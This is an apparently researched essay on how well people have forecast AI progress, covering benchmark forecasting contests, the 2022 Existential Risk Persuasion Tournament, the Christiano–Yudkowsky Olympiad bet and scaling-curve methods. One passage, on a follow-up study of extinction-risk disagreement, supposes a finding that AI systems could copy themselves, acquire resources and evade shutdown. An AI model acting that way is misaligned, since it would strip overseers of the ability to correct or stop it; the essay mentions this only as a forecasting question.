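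In August 2023 researchers reported a MATH score of 84.3% for GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. Commenters on Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether this score counted towards the 2024 target. One, who had helped collect the human scores for MATH, said it did not. The contests behind many of the problems ban calculators, and the students had worked without them. On some problems a short program can try 1,000 possible answers, so a system with this tool might pass without being able to solve them otherwise.

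Others replied that the benchmark should measure what AI can do, and that a calculator runs on the same kind of hardware as the model. The contest's published rules did not ban calculators. In 2022, Steinhardt had listed them among the possible improvements and given a 50% chance that someone would try them. The ruling determined whether the Metaculus forecast of 83% by June 2024 had been met ten months early or the record remained at 69.6%.

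A separate Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), asked for the record before 2025. A ban on calculators was announced in early 2022, and the record without them was 94.8%. The June 2025 record must be at least as high, so Hypermind's forecast of 52% for it was at least 42.8 points too low, and the 88% that Metaculus forecasters had expected for it in July 2022 was at least 6.8 points too low. The June 2024 record must lie between 69.6% and 94.8%, which is consistent with Metaculus' forecast of 83%.

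Metaculus closed *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) to new forecasts in June 2025 and then listed it as waiting to be resolved. It did the same with *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), the question about MMLU, for which forecasters had expected 88% in 2024 and 93% in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that scores on both tests had also exceeded what participants in the 2022 tournament expected. By 2025 a contest on MATH could no longer be much use for measuring forecasting skill, because even a forecast of 100% would have been at most about 5 points too high.

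### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, used harder tests. From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, 421 people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. The results below are from Epoch AI. Instead of percentages, RE-Bench uses a scale on which 0 is the performance of the code a system starts with and 1 is a standard set by human experts. The last column covers the 127 to 149 people per question who also gave a valid 80% interval.

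| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The intervals contained the result 81% of the time on average, close to the intended 80%. The OSWorld share may be too high, because Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3%. The RE-Bench result is also approximate, because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks. Other models released late in the year might have done better.

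The match on FrontierMath was partly luck. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), o3's score was already above the median of forecasts made before its announcement. Epoch AI puts that median about 30 points below the final result, and the median of later forecasts about 10 points above it. The combined figure of 40% was right because the two groups' errors offset each other.

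Someone at Epoch AI had thought even 75% would be a reasonable forecast, because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, and systems seemed likely to solve most of both. But difficulty for people turned out to be an imperfect guide to difficulty for AI, and systems could sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument without doing the full mathematics.

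The median forecast for Cybench was 62%, which was 20 points too low. The starting score that respondents saw was 10 points out of date. If everyone had added those 10 points, the median would have been 72%, so the outdated score explains at most half of the error. Some of the rest probably came from the theory that companies would withhold high hacking scores, but Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company ran.

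On SWE-bench Verified, beliefs about companies led to the opposite error, and the median forecast was 7 points too high. Respondents argued, sensibly, that developers were training specifically for this test and that scores rise quickly in the middle of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI found no clear reason why scores had stopped near 81%, since faulty problems probably made up only 5–10% of the test.

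### A larger miss on revenue

Respondents did worse on questions about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it is higher than the year's total when a company is growing. Some respondents may have forecast the year's total by mistake, but only two of the 33 who explained their answers clearly did so.

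The median forecast was too low, again partly because of an outdated starting figure. AI Digest had listed $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. The actual factor was 4.8. The final figure was 1.9 times the forecast because the starting figure was too low by a factor of 1.36 and the forecast growth was too low by a factor of 1.4. Only 58% of the 80% intervals contained the result, the lowest share in the survey.

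By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern about technology. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. On three questions about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings, respondents gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65%, and all three events happened. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. The 30% was for a higher rating on chemical, biological and nuclear risks. In mid-2025 the organisers planned to leave that question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system, but they later counted it as a "yes".

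### Why beliefs about human-level AI made little difference

Half of the respondents expected AI to beat people at every task by 2030. This group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions (higher is better), compared with +0.059 for those who expected it later. The gap is tiny relative to the range of individual scores, about −6 to 2, and chance alone would produce one at least as large 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

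Those who expected human-level AI sooner predicted higher scores, for example on FrontierMath. This made their forecasts more accurate on the tests where the median forecast was too low, and less accurate on SWE-bench Verified, where it was too high. People also disagree about what a high score means. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that it is decades away. Someone like Erdil can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think they are weak evidence of how soon AI will do whole jobs.

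The AI Futures Project says that the respondents were about right on benchmarks and that their median date for human-level AI was 2030, which "would naively indicate" that it is on track for that date. The comparison between the groups shows why this inference is naive. If people who expect human-level AI early and people who expect it late predict the scores equally well, the scores are about as likely under either view, so by Bayes' rule the odds between the two views stay about the same.

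Three of the project's staff, known for expecting fast progress, came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They did well on the questions about Cybench and public concern, and worst on those where they had predicted too much progress. Their ranks may not be typical, because all three chose to show their names on the leaderboard.

Cotra came third. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, she scored the forecasts she had registered on 13 December 2024, a week before the o3 announcement. Her forecasts were too high for almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and her revenue forecast of $17 billion was far too low. This surprised her, because people are commonly said to underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate how useful AI will be. She first blamed the revenue error on confusing annualised with total revenue, then realised that she had simply multiplied AI Digest's starting figure by a growth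 rate.

### What changed between the contests

MATH accounts for most of the large apparent improvement in forecasts between 2022 and 2025. Forecasts in the first year of Steinhardt's contest missed by an average of 13.5 points, or 5.5 without MATH. Forecasts for the four percentage-scored tests in the 2025 survey missed by an average of 10.1 points. But scores moved much more in 2025, and a no-change forecast would have missed by 30 to 40 points, depending on whether it started from scores before or after o3. The 2021 forecasters anticipated only 13% of the rise on MATH and just over half of the rise on MMLU. Respondents to the 2025 survey anticipated 57% of the rise on Cybench, 74% on OSWorld and nearly all of it on FrontierMath.

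The difference is probably not due to better forecasters. Hypermind paid its participants, while AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Almost three-quarters of AI Digest's respondents had some experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. The respondents did have the advantage of knowing what had happened on MATH and MMLU. Steinhardt's improvement between 2021 and 2022 suggests that people can learn from such a surprise to expect large jumps, although he also had a much better starting point the second time.

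The starting point probably mattered most. In early December 2024, FrontierMath had a record of 2% and hardly any history, much like MATH in 2021. Forecasters who answered then missed by about 30 points, while those who had seen o3's score missed by about 10. Both groups answered the same question in the same survey, so the new score is a more likely cause of the smaller error than a difference in skill. But people chose when to answer, so the comparison is not a clean experiment.

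Self-selection may also have helped. The respondents were unusually inclined to expect fast progress, so they would look skilful in any year when progress was fast. Respondents who expected human-level AI later than the others had similar scores, but this is only slight evidence against self-selection, because 90% of the whole sample expected human-level AI by 2040. Luck is also hard to rule out, because the results cover only five benchmarks in a single year and a few new models drove the results on all five.

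AI Digest and the AI Futures Project opened another survey in January 2026, but its questions about the end of the year are not yet due for scoring. Cotra separately named five tasks that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones with a 20% chance, so she expected about five successes in all. She reviewed these forecasts in mid-August, with the help of two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). By then, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably make a simple story game from a one-paragraph description, but it was far from able to organise a wedding.

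She counted a fourth task, writing a publishable mathematics paper, as achieved in spirit, though others doubted that AI could explain its results well enough. She thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. If five successes had been arriving at an even pace, there would have been about three by then, so a count of three or four only weakly supports that figure. She also points out that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

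## The 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters

The Hypermind and AI Digest contests were open to anyone. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more selective event, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as artificial intelligence, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers wanted to collect probabilities for catastrophes, including human extinction, and to see whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. They also asked about nearer-term events, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

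### Recruitment, stages and payment

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its design in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). About 500 people applied, and research assistants checked which of them were experts. Karger calls the participants a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on the project. Three superforecasters told him they would not join because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so the superforecasters who did take part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general.

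Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants had to explain their reasoning at every stage, and their explanations totalled more than five million words.

Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, so relatively few people answered each shorter-run question. For example, Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that only 32 to 34 superforecasters and nine AI experts answered the question about the date of "advanced AI". Experts also dropped out at a much higher rate than superforecasters.

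The organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on a proper scoring rule, and paid prizes for explanations that teammates found useful. Neither method can reward a correct forecast about 2100. For such questions they used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for correctly predicting another group's forecasts. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) recommends this method for topics where no outcome will be known in time.

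Karger cites an experiment with 1,500 members of the public on questions that did have answers. A third received no reward for accuracy, a third were paid for forecasts close to the truth, and a third were paid for forecasts close to those of superforecasters. The last two groups did about equally well, and both beat the first. However, the last method depends on the group whose forecasts people are asked to predict. If superforecasters share a mistaken view of AI, a participant who sees the mistake earns more by repeating it. The organisers therefore also asked for each person's own view, without a reward, and published mostly those answers.

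### The four AI questions

Four of the resolved questions concerned AI's performance on tests. One was about MATH and another about MMLU, two benchmarks where progress had already surprised the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest. The third was about QuALITY, which tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text, and the fourth was about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

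| Question | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For the three benchmarks, these are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, since any exact score would have a tiny probability. If so, the results fell at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of the experts' forecasts, and none of these three misses is remarkable by itself. The superforecasters' errors are harder to excuse, because they gave the MATH result a chance of about 1 in 11, the MMLU result 1 in 14 and Olympiad gold 1 in 43. Both groups underestimated progress in all four cases, but the results are not independent, because better language models contributed to all of them.

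The experts' figures may be based on very few people's answers. If about as many AI experts answered the benchmark questions as answered the question on advanced AI, one or two different answers could have changed the median a lot.

Hadshar collects the arguments that teams gave for expecting advanced AI to arrive late. Some argued that bigger models might stop bringing regular improvements, or that developers might run out of training text. Teams also cited failed AI predictions by Ray Kurzweil and others, and some participants thought Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. Earlier enthusiasts' poor record is a reason to start from a low probability, but it is not evidence of how fast test scores were rising in 2022.

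Participants probably also underestimated how much developers would spend. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median AI expert expected $65 million. In September 2024, Karger thought both forecasts would turn out too low, especially the superforecasters'. Forecasters who underestimate spending on training will tend to underestimate benchmark scores too.

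### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Both groups made the opposite error on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million tonnes. These carbon removal forecasts were 32 and 60 times the actual amount, much larger errors than any on the AI benchmarks.

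The specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI, but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Perhaps people who work on a technology generally expect more progress in it, and AI happened to advance faster than the superforecasters expected. Two climate questions are too few to establish this, but they make it harder to attribute the AI experts' greater accuracy entirely to their knowledge of AI.

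Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. So skill or effort improved accuracy, but being a specialist made little difference.

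### Why simple rules are hard to beat

Individual participants still did no better than forecasts that assumed no change or continued the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events and quantities that change slowly.

The no-change forecast gives an unlikely event a probability of zero. Suppose there are ten independent questions, each about an event with a true chance of 3%, and a perfectly informed forecaster answers 3% every time. There is a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) that none of the events happens, in which case the no-change forecast gets a perfect Brier score of 0 and the forecaster gets a slightly worse 0.0009. The forecaster scores better only in the other 26% of cases. The forecaster's average score is still better, at 0.0291 against 0.03, but it would take a great many questions to show this. Under the log score,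 the no-change forecast would get an infinitely bad score if even one of the events happened.

The rules have an advantage on slow-moving quantities for a different reason. If a share rises from 12% to 12.3% over two years, a no-change forecast misses by 0.3 points, while a thoughtful forecaster who expects 13% misses by 0.7. The forecaster gets the direction right but does worse, because the error in estimating the change is larger than the change itself.

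The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. It also could not correct for the low expectations of AI that most participants shared.

AI benchmark records change often and quickly, so assuming no change and extending the trend should give forecasts of very different accuracy. The MATH record was 50.3% at the end of June 2022 and 94.8% by the end of 2024, so a no-change forecast would have missed by 44.5 points. A forecaster who added 2.9 points a month, the rate Steinhardt had calculated, would have reached 100% in late 2023 and, by stopping there, missed by 5.2 points. The trend forecast was far more accurate, although it rested on a single jump. AI had never won gold at the Olympiad, so a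 no-change forecast would have predicted no gold, and there were hardly any earlier results from which to extend a trend.

### Near-term accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers had hoped to learn whose views on distant risks deserve more trust. The groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups gave almost the same estimate, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, so the experts did not give every disaster a higher probability.

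The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore gave no reason to side with the forecasters who were more worried about AI or with those who were less worried.

A real connection could exist and still be hard to see in these data. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Luck also affects a score based on at most 38 questions, and it pulls the observed correlation towards zero:

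observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

If skill accounts for half the variation, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.21, and the tournament would probably have detected it. If skill accounts for a fifth, the correlation would appear as 0.13 and probably go undetected. The finding is therefore better evidence against a strong link than against a modest one. It also covers only one period, and the same forecasts would have produced a different ranking if progress in AI had stalled in 2023.

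A larger obstacle is that participants who disagreed about 2100 mostly made similar forecasts for 2024. Before any scoring, the organisers compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried and found little difference in their short-run forecasts, so the results could not strongly favour either group. Karger compares this to being near the start of a curve, when it is still hard to tell whether the curve is flat or exponential.

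Four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this is what one would expect if people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when no result will prove them wrong. But someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only once it is much more capable would also make ordinary short-run forecasts and extreme long-run ones.

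A follow-up study looked for near-term events that would settle the disagreement over AI extinction risk. Its 22 participants were split evenly between a worried group, which typically put the risk at 25%, and a sceptical group, which typically put it at 0.1%. The most informative question they found about events before 2030 was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. Another question they considered was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The sceptics said this conclusion would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but they saw only about a 1% chance of it happening, so they did not expect to change their minds.

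### Inconsistent long-range forecasts

The long-range AI forecasts have another weakness that is already apparent, which is that they seem to depend on how AI is defined. The median superforecaster expected advanced AI by 2060 and the median AI expert by 2046. The question defined it as a single system that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it and do well on interview-level programming problems. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070. The survey's definition was stricter, requiring cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, so superforecasters could have believed both answers without contradiction.

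The answers about economic growth are harder to reconcile. Hadshar reports that in the same survey the median AI expert gave a 15% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 5% chance that it would do so before 2100. Anything that happens before 2070 also happens before 2100, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. The superforecasters' answers were also inconsistent, though by less, at 3.8% and 3%. The 2070 question was about "transformative AI", defined by that rate of growth, and respondents may have reacted to the term and ignored its definition. Since the experts' answers to two nearly identical questions differed by a factor of three, there is little reason to take either number literally.

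The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, so the two groups' accuracy on this question would differ much more after a "yes" than after a "no".

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on Olympiad gold

Before the tournament began, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had publicly disagreed about the Olympiad. Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, generally expected progress to be continuous in areas where many people invest. On this view, AI should greatly speed up economic growth before it becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity. Yudkowsky, who has long warned of that threat, thought the future was harder to predict and expected less warning. He thought the global economy was more likely to double within a four-year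 period before the world ended if Christiano's view was right than if his own was.

That difference is hard to bet on, because Yudkowsky probably couldn't collect his winnings if he was right. After an exchange in November 2021, they settled on a narrower question. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the IMO could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one could solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold-medal ability by the end of 2025.

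Christiano had started lower. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he recalled that he had said less than 4% before looking at actual problems and medal thresholds. A contestant can sometimes win gold by solving four of the six problems, and some problems that are hard for people can be solved by mechanical methods. With four contests, at least one might well have problems that suit a machine. He doubled his forecast because of these details, although they reveal little about the general course of AI.

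He also worked out in advance how much the result should count. If an AI won gold, the evidence would favour Yudkowsky by 16 to 8, or 2 to 1. If none did, it would favour Christiano by 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. A reader who had trusted them equally would give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight after a gold. One commenter thought this was too much, since neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's view much.

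An AI reached silver-medal standard in July 2024. A year later OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's account of the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet access, and proofs written in ordinary language. The model solved five of the six problems but failed on the sixth, which was the hardest under Christiano's definition, so the result did not count against his 4% forecast. The market on gold resolved as "yes", which Christiano confirmed.

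Yudkowsky's forecast was the better of the two, but he gave only a lower bound, and 16% is a low probability for something that happened. An uninformed forecast of 50% would have scored better than either. Early in 2022, a trader who thought the market's probability on the same question was far too high pushed it down from 58% to 40%. Christiano's forecast was close to the 8.6% that the tournament's experts gave later that year and more than three times the superforecasters' 2.3%. The superforecasters could update until the end of October, four months after Minerva's large gain on MATH.

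The result is weaker evidence about the two men's theories of progress. Christiano had warned that it would have little bearing on extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. He also expected it to have little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. But he also said that a gold would raise his probability of a sudden, rapid takeoff in AI ability from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, roughly doubling the odds of each.

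The first of those updates should be smaller because of how the gold was won. He had expected success to depend on engineering aimed at the problem, but OpenAI said its model did not rely on task-specific methods. Silver one year and gold the next also looks more like steady improvement than a sudden leap. On this evidence, Yudkowsky was closer about the date, but the path to gold fits Christiano's expectations at least as well.

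## Fitting curves to benchmark scores

Christiano and Yudkowsky had almost no past results to extrapolate from when forecasting the date of Olympiad gold. Most benchmarks soon have several scores, and a forecaster can then fit a curve to them. The forecaster has to choose which curve to use and whether to plot the scores against dates or something else.

### Straight lines and logistic curves

Suppose the best score on a test rises from 10% to 30% in a year. A straight line adds another 20 points every year. A logistic curve, the usual S-shaped curve, multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor each year. A score of 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and 30% is odds of 3 to 7, so the odds grew by a factor of 27/7, or about 3.9. Multiplying by the same factor again gives odds of 1.65 to 1, or a score of 62%.

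| Years after the 30% score | Straight line | Logistic curve, 100% ceiling | Logistic curve, 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| 2 | 70% | 86% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 96% | 87% |

All three curves pass exactly through both known scores, so the data give no reason to prefer one. The ordinary logistic curve reaches 90% about nine months before the straight line, but reaches 99% about seven months after it. The last column assumes that a tenth of the answer key is wrong, so even a system that answered every question correctly would score only 90%. The choice of curve is therefore a judgement about the test and how progress works, and it can move the forecast date by months or years.

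### Training computation in place of dates

When forecasters fit a curve to scores by date, time only stands in for the computing, data and better algorithms that improve AI. They can instead plot scores against the amount of computation used in training, usually on a logarithmic scale. A developer can then predict a planned model's score from its computing budget, and an outsider can estimate how slower spending would affect scores.

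David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) fitted logistic curves to scores in this way. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen counted only the minimum computation needed to produce an equally good model. He made this adjustment because developers often train small models, which are cheaper to run, on more data than is efficient. Owen's study also found that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve.

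Averages over many tests are easier to predict than single tests, though most forecasting questions are about one named benchmark. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) used a twentieth of the computation to predict a larger model's average error rate to within 0.05% of its actual value, and predicted another model's to within 3.6%. Its predictions for individual tasks were much noisier. Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. If forecasts for 25 tasks each miss by about 10 points in random directions, the forecast of the average will miss by only about 2.

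Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on how task scores change as models get better at predicting text. Scores closely followed the expected trend in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Reliability also depends on how far a forecast extrapolates. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of open research models, and found that forecasts for the largest model were reliable only if they drew on a model that used at least about a hundredth as much computation. Even then, the relative error levelled off at around 10%.

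Fits against computation have two further problems. Algorithms improve, so the same computation produces more ability each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about 6 a year, with a range of 1 to 50. Developers also keep their training computation figures secret. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found estimates for only 8 of 27 closed systems, and for none of those released in 2026.

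### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

Developers know their own figures and can train a series of small models by the same method. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast that the company registered before it finished training GPT-4. The test was HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI fitted a curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation:

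average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here C is the computation, α and k are constants, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. If k is 0.1, multiplying the computation by 1,000 halves the left-hand side. Halving the logarithm of a pass rate is the same as taking the square root of the pass rate, so a typical pass rate of 25% rises to 50%.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reports that the forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

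This is better evidence than a hindcast, because OpenAI could not adjust the curve after seeing the result. However, the method only works for problems that even the smallest model occasionally solves, so it can't predict when a model will start to solve problems that all the smaller ones fail, which is often what people most want to know. The same report describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating it would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

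### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described abilities that small models lack and that appear abruptly once models pass a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example. If such jumps are real and common, forecasters cannot predict them by fitting curves to the scores of smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Steady improvement can look like a jump on problems with several steps, as in the earlier MATH example, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same effect with a pass mark. If four models produce answers of quality 40, 50, 60 and 70, but the test only counts answers above 65, the first three models score zero and the fourth gets full marks. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing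 scores with continuous ones, most of the curves became smooth. They accepted that some real jumps could exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

Later experiments suggest that some do. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on MMLU and a similar Chinese test. Scores began to improve only once the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a threshold. The same turning point appeared in two continuous metrics, including the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

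*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeated the same training with different random starting points. On an addition task, the results fell into separate clusters, even when performance was measured on a continuous scale. Chance can therefore affect whether a model acquires an ability, and a forecast of one model's score may need a distribution with two peaks instead of a single central estimate.

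The dispute is also about what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that a rise from 5% to 10%, 20% and then 90% across four increasingly large models would not meet Schaeffer and colleagues' threshold for a sudden ability.

Scoring rules probably explain many of the jumps in benchmark scores, but not all. Even where they do, a forecaster usually has to predict the official score, which still jumps. The underlying smooth quantity helps only if the forecaster can measure it in today's models and knows how it translates into a score.

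### Measuring progress before the score moves

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for a quantity of this kind. They gave a model an expert's written solution and measured how well it predicted each successive word or word fragment. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right steps well. They combined ten such measures with eight ways of weighting parts of the solution to produce 80 candidate "proxy metrics".

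They then tried to forecast the final scores of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, on ten benchmarks. They used only the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps, about an eighteenth of the computation. For each benchmark, they fitted curves to the earlier part of the data and picked the proxy whose curve best predicted the rest.

| Predictor | Average miss, ten benchmarks | Miss on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
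| Proxy metric | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |
| Logistic curve on computation | 5.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Exponential curve on loss | 5.9 points | 9.4 points |

On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the curve based on loss overshot the final score. All three methods had fitted the early HellaSwag data well, so a close fit to past scores did not guarantee a good forecast.

The proxy was the best predictor on five of the ten benchmarks. Its average error is lower mainly because it made fewer large errors. The test covers a single model and fairly easy multiple-choice benchmarks. The method requires access to the model during training, so it is more useful to developers than to someone predicting the record score two years ahead.

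### Forecasting in two steps

Outsiders usually know only models' release dates and scores. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways to forecast benchmark scores from this information and estimates of computation, using 38 models and six benchmarks. Predicting the best models' scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 points. First predicting a measure of general ability, based on scores across many tests, and then converting it into a benchmark score reduced the error to 8.2 points. Using ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, gave an error of 9.5 points. These differences are uncertain because few models set records.

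They chose the version based on ratings because almost all leading models had ratings, and they published forecasts for January 2026. These can be compared with the median forecasts from the AI Digest survey, which closed a month earlier.

| Benchmark | Two-step forecast | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

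The formula and the survey were almost equally accurate on the first two benchmarks and missed in the same direction, but the survey was much more accurate on RE-Bench. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues had only scores from systems without much tuning for the task. They had also warned that their method might be too conservative, because it ignored the gains from letting models compute for longer before answering.

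### One scale for many tests

Ho and colleagues take the idea of general ability further. They place models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that a trend can continue after any one test is saturated. Their equation is:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers estimated these values together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Models scored on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. To fix the scale, the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, to 0 and its slope to 1.

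On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4, a model with a capability of 2.0 scores 12%, one at 2.55 scores 55%, and one at 3.1 scores 92%. Models much beyond that range get nearly the same score, but harder benchmarks can still separate them. If capability rises at a steady rate, the score on each benchmark follows a logistic curve over time. The method therefore extrapolates a single straight line for capability instead of a separate logistic curve for each benchmark.

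The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's gain is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was at 2.65 units, and extending the line gives about 4.4 by October 2028. The paper gives the gain over those three years as 1.65 units in one place and 1.8 in another, and only 1.8 leads to 4.4.

The choice of trend matters more than this discrepancy. The data also fit two lines, with a rate of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Over three years, the slower rate would add about 1.1 units and the faster one 2.1. The evidence for a break is only suggestive, because the same test detected acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. But a forecast made in September 2024 would have been slightly too low for the following year, probably because developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a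 problem at length before answering.

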